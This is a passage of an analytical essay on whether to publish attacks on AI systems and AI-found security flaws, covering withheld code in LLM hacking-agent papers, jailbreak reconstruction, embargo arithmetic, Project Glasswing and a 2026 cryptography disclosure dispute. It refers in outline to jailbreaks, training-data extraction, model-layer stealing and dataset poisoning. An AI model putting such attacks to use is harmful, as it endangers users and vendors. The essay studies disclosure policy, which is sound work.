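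The forums also leave out some of the people most likely to read research. Hughes and colleagues did not study state-backed hackers or organised crime groups, and anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep it quiet. The researchers reply that sellers on the forums are eager to advertise, so real successes should have left more traces. That is a fair point about products for sale, but a weaker one about attacks a group keeps for its own use.

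A researcher could test the link more directly by searching the forum discussions for arXiv links and the names of published attacks, then comparing the date of each paper with the date the attack first appeared in the discussions. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which collected the discussions, licenses them to other academics. Many matches would be the first good evidence of criminals working from preprints, though finding few would not rule out indirect use.

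### What withheld code costs other researchers

Secrecy makes it harder to check a paper or build on it. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) tested whether language models could take full control of a Linux computer after getting into it as an ordinary user. In the version accepted for publication in October 2025, they compare their work with six earlier papers on hacking with language models. Only one had released its code and prompts, and its system needed a person to carry out the steps. Two had published only example prompts, and the other three, all from one group, had published neither code nor prompts.

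That group withheld its materials for security reasons. Happe and colleagues consider the three papers highly relevant but write that "their impact is reduced" because essential parts are missing. They could not properly compare one of the systems with earlier work and had to guess at its design from the techniques and graphs in the paper.

In the same paper, the group reported that its system's success rate fell by about half without either its background documents or its detailed instructions, neither of which it released. In another paper, removing the undisclosed documents cut the success rate to about a quarter. Withholding this material presumably made the systems harder for criminals to copy, but it also hid from other researchers much of what made them work.

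The secrecy also makes it hard to check a result that matters for disclosure, because other researchers cannot rerun the experiment without the group's code and prompts. The remaining paper reported that an agent using GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known software flaws when it had detailed information about them, but only 7% without it. This would suggest that published descriptions greatly help automated attackers.

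Happe and colleagues benefit from this comparison, since theirs is the only system in their table that they count as fully reproducible. But they released their program, their test records and the virtual machines they attacked, which shows that some research on hacking agents can be open. The weaknesses in those machines were planted, so publishing the details did not expose anyone's product.

Missing code is common across the field, and fear of misuse is probably not the main reason. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 papers that used machine learning and were published at the four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. They could find no code for 60% of the papers. Many such papers describe ways to detect attacks, so their authors would have little reason to fear misuse.

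Apruzzese and colleagues found that 51% of their 88 papers had released code, although most of those papers were about attacks. The two studies covered different years and used different search methods, but together they don't suggest that attack researchers are more secretive than others.

Having the code is often not enough. Olszewski and colleagues spent up to an hour setting up and debugging each artifact they found, and could not run 56% of them. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann et al., 2026) uses the same data and reports that only 20% of the tested code gave the published results. If that 20% applies to the 298 papers with artifacts, about 60 of the original 744 papers, or 8%, could be fully checked. The work took roughly eight person-years, more than most research groups could spare for checking other people's results.

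Newer figures are only a little more encouraging. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) looked at 104 papers on using AI to confirm suspected software flaws, 59 of which had publicly available materials. Chen tried a sample of 18. Ten ran as described, and one more ran after repairs to the software environment. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that 504 of 1,892 available artifacts (27%) from the four leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 contained no code.

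AI could reduce this loss for researchers the same way it makes attacks easier to copy. So far it has worked better on jailbreaks than on security research in general. An AI agent that Heye and colleagues tested could set up only 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run.

Independent checks seem to help. Olszewski and colleagues reported that artifacts evaluated by conference committees worked more often than the rest, although authors may have been more willing to submit code for evaluation if they knew it worked.

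*Jailbreak Foundry* shows that, in the laboratory, specialists with AI can rebuild many jailbreaks in under an hour, often without the original code. In the field, the threat reports and the forum study show attackers mostly managing with simpler methods, though neither source would reliably reveal someone working quietly from a paper. Happe and colleagues' experience shows a real loss to other researchers. The wider studies show how common missing and broken code is, but they do not distinguish code that authors withheld for safety from code they never got round to sharing.

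## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

A paper about an attack can help some readers carry it out and help others stop it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the conditions that decide which effect is larger. They wrote soon after a public argument over OpenAI's initial decision not to release its text generator GPT-2 in full. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and leave out the wider benefits of open science. Those benefits might make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

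### What decides the balance

Publishing a paper adds little danger if attackers already know its findings, whether from their own work or from other attackers, and little protection if defenders already know them too. Shevlane and Dafoe think that large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers, are sometimes the most likely to make a discovery on their own. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and its owners do not know which ones to look for.

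Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument and want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question suits a conference writing its rules, but a single team cannot make its rivals follow its decision. If it knows a competing preprint is coming, it has to plan its embargo around that.

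Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some never look at research, and others lack the money or skill to turn a description into a working tool. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Each part of a publication helps different people. A new idea is most useful to strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, while code is most useful to people who could not have written it from the description. A trained model helps those who cannot afford to train their own.

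Withholding code protects mainly against less skilled attackers. It protects less than it did in 2020 because AI can now rebuild many jailbreaks from a paper in about half an hour.

Defenders gain from a paper only if a fix is possible, which depends partly on whether the weakness is superficial or part of how the system works. The benefit also depends on how many people start looking for a solution after reading the paper, and on whether defenders can detect the attack in time to respond.

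Finally, the fix has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once. In 2003, a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for doing so. The only simple and complete remedy he knew of was to replace the locks, building by building, with ones that have no master key.

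Applied to the attacks described earlier, these tests give mixed answers.

| Attack | Would attackers have known anyway? | Fix | Who got the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | Partly, since outsiders had seen the odd output but not understood it | A block on one kind of prompt | OpenAI's users, but perhaps not Microsoft's |
| Stealing a model's final layer, 2024 | Probably, since another team found the flaw independently | A change that made the attack about ten times as expensive | Users of OpenAI's and Google's services |
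| Poisoning image collections, 2023 | Unknown | A check that rejects altered pictures | Users of six of the ten collections |
| Jailbreaks, 2026 | Often, for the simplest ones | Filters and changes to later models | Users of hosted models, but not of copies already downloaded |

The fix for the poisoning attack was the most complete but the hardest to spread. The fixes for the two attacks on OpenAI's models were less complete but easier to spread. A single score for "AI research" would hide this difference.

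### The trouble with borrowing from software

Both sides in the argument over GPT-2 drew on software security. OpenAI called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, cited security research to justify releasing his own team's language model immediately. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who rebuilt GPT-2, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

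Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosure usually improves software security. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them without help. They warn that the conclusion applies only where these conditions hold.

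Their main counterexample is a telephone fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice. The fraud worked because people trust familiar voices, a useful habit that no software patch can remove. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

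Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They offered no measurements and did not weight the factors they listed, so two careful people could use the list and disagree.

They were also writing mainly about people using AI as a weapon, which is a different problem from an attack on an AI system. A jailbreak or a data leak falls somewhere between a software flaw and a faked voice. The vendor of a hosted chatbot can change it for every user within a day, which favours disclosure, but the change usually leaves the underlying weakness in place. People who cite software to argue for 90-day embargoes on model flaws are relying on the vendor's ability to make changes quickly and overlooking the weakness that usually remains.

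### A worked comparison

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose a flaw causes 10 units of harm a day once it is public, and 2 units a day while only its independent finders know about it. Publication pressures the vendor, which then produces a fix in 30 days rather than the 60 it takes after a private report. Every user gets the fix immediately, and it ends the harm.

| Situation | Publish at once | Embargo |
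|---|---|---|
| Harm before publication is 2 a day | 30 × 10 = 300 | 60 × 2 = 120 |
| Harm before publication is 9 a day | 30 × 10 = 300 | 60 × 9 = 540 |
| Harm is 2 a day, but the vendor ignores the report until publication on day 90 | 30 × 10 = 300 | 90 × 2 + 30 × 10 = 480 |
| Harm is 2 a day and no fix is possible, over one year with a 90-day embargo | 365 × 10 = 3,650 | 90 × 2 + 275 × 10 = 2,930 |

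The embargo leads to much less total harm in the first case but more in the second, where attackers are already doing almost as much damage as they would after publication. The two policies lead to equal harm when harm before publication is 5 a day. The vendor takes twice as long under secrecy in this example, so secrecy reduces total harm only if it cuts the daily harm by more than half.

An embargo that ends early can still be worthwhile. Suppose a rival publishes the flaw on day 20. By then the vendor has done a third of the work, and at its faster pace it needs another 20 days to finish. The total harm is 40 plus 200, or 240, which is less than 300. An embargo is not worthwhile if the vendor does nothing, as in the third case. Researchers who get no reply for several weeks therefore have a reason to publish sooner than planned.

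The last case most closely resembles a flaw in a trained model. A 90-day embargo saves 720 units, or 8 per day, and the daily saving never shrinks. By this arithmetic, the researchers should never publish, since a year of silence would lose only 730 units.

That conclusion depends on leaving out the defences that other researchers would have developed after reading the paper. Suppose their work reduces the harm from 10 units a day to 1 after 60 days. Publishing immediately would then cause 905 units of harm in the first year, which is still more than silence would cause. But silence would continue to cause 2 units a day, so publishing would become the less harmful choice after 540 days. Over two years, publishing would cause 1,270 units of harm, compared with 1,460 for silence.

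Nobody can know beforehand whether publishing an attack will lead to a lasting defence. Adversarial training grew out of openly published attacks and still helps, but researchers have broken dozens of other defences. Even a small chance of a lasting defence is worth more when the weakness is likely to last longer.

The illustration also leaves out what users can do to protect themselves before the vendor has a fix. And it treats all harm as interchangeable, though the people hurt by early publication may not be the ones later defences protect.

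### Measurements from software

Economists have mostly studied the timing of disclosure through theory. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Kannan and Telang (2005) and Arora and colleagues (2008) took the probability that someone finds a flaw as given, much as the illustration above does. Ransbotham and colleagues (2012) used real differences between disclosure regimes and markets for flaws. All of this work concerns ordinary software.

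Some of the numbers in the illustration can be compared with real data. Mosk cites a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras, who found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public. An increase that large, far above the fivefold one assumed above, favours an embargo when attackers have not yet found the flaw. But attackers exploited only about 1% of the software flaws published since January 2024 within three months, as far as public records show.

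The assumption that a private report brings a fix in 60 days looks optimistic. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a coordinating body that passes researchers' reports to vendors. Before April 2026, the large technology companies in his study fixed only 28% of their flaws in these records within 90 days, and other vendors fixed 35%. The large companies took about 109 days on average, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The records cover only flaws that vendors eventually fixed, so the true figures are probably worse. In the illustration, the harm from a 109-day embargo would be 218, which is still less than the harm from publishing at once, but by a much smaller margin.

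Some flaws are already under attack when they become public. Mosk cites 2026 research showing that these flaws stay open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects the attack. An embargo makes little sense in these cases, because it would mostly withhold information from defenders.

For AI models, the harm an attack causes before publication is the least certain quantity. A software flaw may be known only to its finder, but many jailbreaks are simple enough for users to discover by accident. These jailbreaks could cause nearly as much harm before publication as after it, in which case an embargo would be worse than publishing immediately.

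### Early access for defenders

Mosk mainly discusses a different way of helping defenders, by giving them a powerful tool before anyone else has it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let a group of large American organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They could use it only for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software.

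Mosk compared 13 of these organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. He counted the flaws made public in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the launch. This method assumes that the number of flaws would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the project. The groups had followed similar trends in the months before the launch. Mosk also found no effect when he tested a false launch date one year earlier, which supports the assumption.

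| Outcome for the Glasswing firms | Result |
|---|---|
| Published flaws, relative to Chinese firms | Up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws, relative to Chinese firms | About two and a half times as many |
| Flaws found by a firm's own staff | From about 4 to 32 per firm each month |
| Time to fix flaws reported from outside | No detectable slowdown |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month, relative to Chinese firms | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% |

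The estimated increase in published flaws depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the estimate was less certain. These firms resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have received access in June, so Mosk had to end this comparison in May, before most of the increase occurred. The smaller figure may therefore reflect an early stage of the same effect, but the Chinese comparison may also exaggerate the effect.

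The share of flaws that were exploited fell mostly because more flaws were published, while the number exploited did not change. If a firm publishes 120% more flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%. Mosk considers the results consistent with defenders finding flaws that attackers had not yet reached. But if attackers would soon have used those flaws, the number exploited should eventually fall, and the study period may have been too short to show it.

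The 13 firms together published roughly 470 more flaws a month, and Mosk found no sign of additional attacks. This is the more useful result for the debate on publication. Vendors usually publish such flaws with a fix, so the result supports disclosure in that form, but it does not show that publishing without a fix would be equally safe.

Independent researchers, who had no access to the model, changed which companies' products they examined. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This shift may have spread some of the benefit to companies outside the project.

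Fixing flaws may still have become a bottleneck. Anthropic said that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them not yet public. Publishing 10,000 flaws at 470 a month would take about 21 months. Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws that vendors had already fixed, and he could not see whether users had installed the fixes.

The study's findings apply only partly to AI models. Early access helped because a programmer could remove each flaw after the model found it. A vendor that used the same approach to find thousands of new jailbreaks would learn a lot about its model, but could not fix them one at a time. Early warning would be more useful for the software around the model, such as the permissions of an AI agent that reads email.

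Giving defenders a head start also requires deciding who counts as a defender. Anthropic chose its partners, and its rules excluded Chinese and Russian firms regardless of their intentions. Many people outside those countries use Chinese routers and phones, and a project that excluded the manufacturers did not make those people safer.

### Openness, staged release and withholding

Full openness works best when attackers already know the method or when there is nobody to warn, as with the early papers on adversarial examples. Supporters of openness also say that knowing about an attack lets people make their own decisions. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this knowledge helps little when users can do nothing about the danger.

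An embargo makes sense when a known vendor can fix or at least mitigate the flaw. It becomes hard to justify when the vendor does not respond, many companies' products share the flaw, or customers can protect themselves only by changing how they use the product.

Staged release gives different people access at different times. Grover's designers published their code immediately but gave the largest version of the model only to researchers who requested it by email, then released it to everyone several months later. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with Astra, a much more capable model. It planned a broad release but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

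Two Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 partly to show that delaying a model's release is futile, since an attacker could do the same. They showed that capable students could do it, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that one should consider all possible attackers, not just the most capable, and many of them could not have rebuilt the model. A delay can therefore be useful even if it does not stop everyone.

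arXiv shows every reader the same paper on the same evening, so its authors cannot stage a release by audience. They can stage it by content, posting the paper first and the code later. They can also tilt a release towards defenders, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest, by putting extra work into detection tools or practical advice and publishing those first. Few of the attack preprints from 2026 did much of this.

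Withholding a result permanently is rare in machine learning but normal in some other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of 1960s research on uranium enrichment. Publishing it would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build better shelters. China applies a milder version to software. Since 2021, according to Mosk, it has forbidden researchers to publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, and vendors must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. If a vendor never fixes a flaw, the ministry still knows about it, but users are not told.

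### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a discovery that affects far more people than any jailbreak. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public.

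Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the US government about the encryption flaws their models found and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also did not name the affected systems, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out.

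Anthropic had been far more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with AI, one on a new digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company's choices in July and December follow the usual practice of responsible disclosure, which is to publish less when the danger to existing users is greater.

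Officials' warnings have been hard to interpret. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of national security systems to move to newer cryptography immediately. It called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", Paoletto reported in the Newsweek article *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, although neither notice gave a date.

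#### Whether research stopped

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarised the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

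Later accounts disagree about what followed. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them had. Reuters reported the same day that all three leading companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking as Top Labs Pause Crypto*). The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to*. In their joint statement, the companies defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities but mention neither a request nor a pause.

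The reported request for a pause goes well beyond an embargo, because it would stop researchers from making the discovery at all. Reuters also described proposals to require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at important findings, and limit what ordinary customers can do with AI models in this area. The limits on customers would affect university cryptographers, who publish openly and increasingly need these models for their work.

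#### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same results, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She does welcome closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and she considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if people need time to assess it and respond.

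Goldwasser also thinks cryptography became strong because people spent decades attacking it in public. People trust a cipher because it has survived those attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products and declares this interest in her article, but the argument is much older than her company.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in support of continued testing. Her article came out the day before their statement, so she was not endorsing their decision to withhold methods and dates without saying for how long.

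One difficulty with her distinction is that an unpublished discovery can still leak. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If they are right, the research creates a risk even when nobody publishes it. How much risk it adds depends on how soon others would make the same discovery anyway, which is the first of Shevlane and Dafoe's tests.

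Two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others with similar models could too. According to Mosk, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar in cryptography, secrecy might give defenders about half a year. Some of that time has already passed, since VandeHei dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer.

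#### What secrecy costs here

These weaknesses have a known fix, unlike most flaws in AI models. The US standards agency, NIST, has published newer encryption methods that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect them.

However, replacing cryptography across the internet is slow. The two companies have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, which could still be almost seven months after their statement. Most organisations know less and have smaller budgets, so a 90-day embargo would end long before they were ready. Changing systems later also does not protect messages sent earlier, because anyone who has recorded the encrypted messages can keep them until a method of reading them appears.

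Withholding the method harms defenders less than it usually would, because the advice is the same whichever system is weak. But defenders can't tell what to replace first. Bitcoin, for example, uses a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove who authorised a payment, and the companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect it. Attackers don't know either, but bitcoin owners are the ones who have to make a decision now.

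More seriously, outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance about the newer methods. Governments are asking the world to rely on those methods sooner than planned, when AI has become much better at breaking codes. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, saw this as an ideal moment for AI to become good at public attacks on cryptography, because the new systems are still being chosen and any that survive would deserve more confidence. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems cryptography depends on.

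The companies could lessen this problem without publishing an attack. They could let a few independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and state publicly whether the findings threaten the newer methods. They could also set a date for reviewing the decision to withhold the details, so that secrecy does not continue by default.
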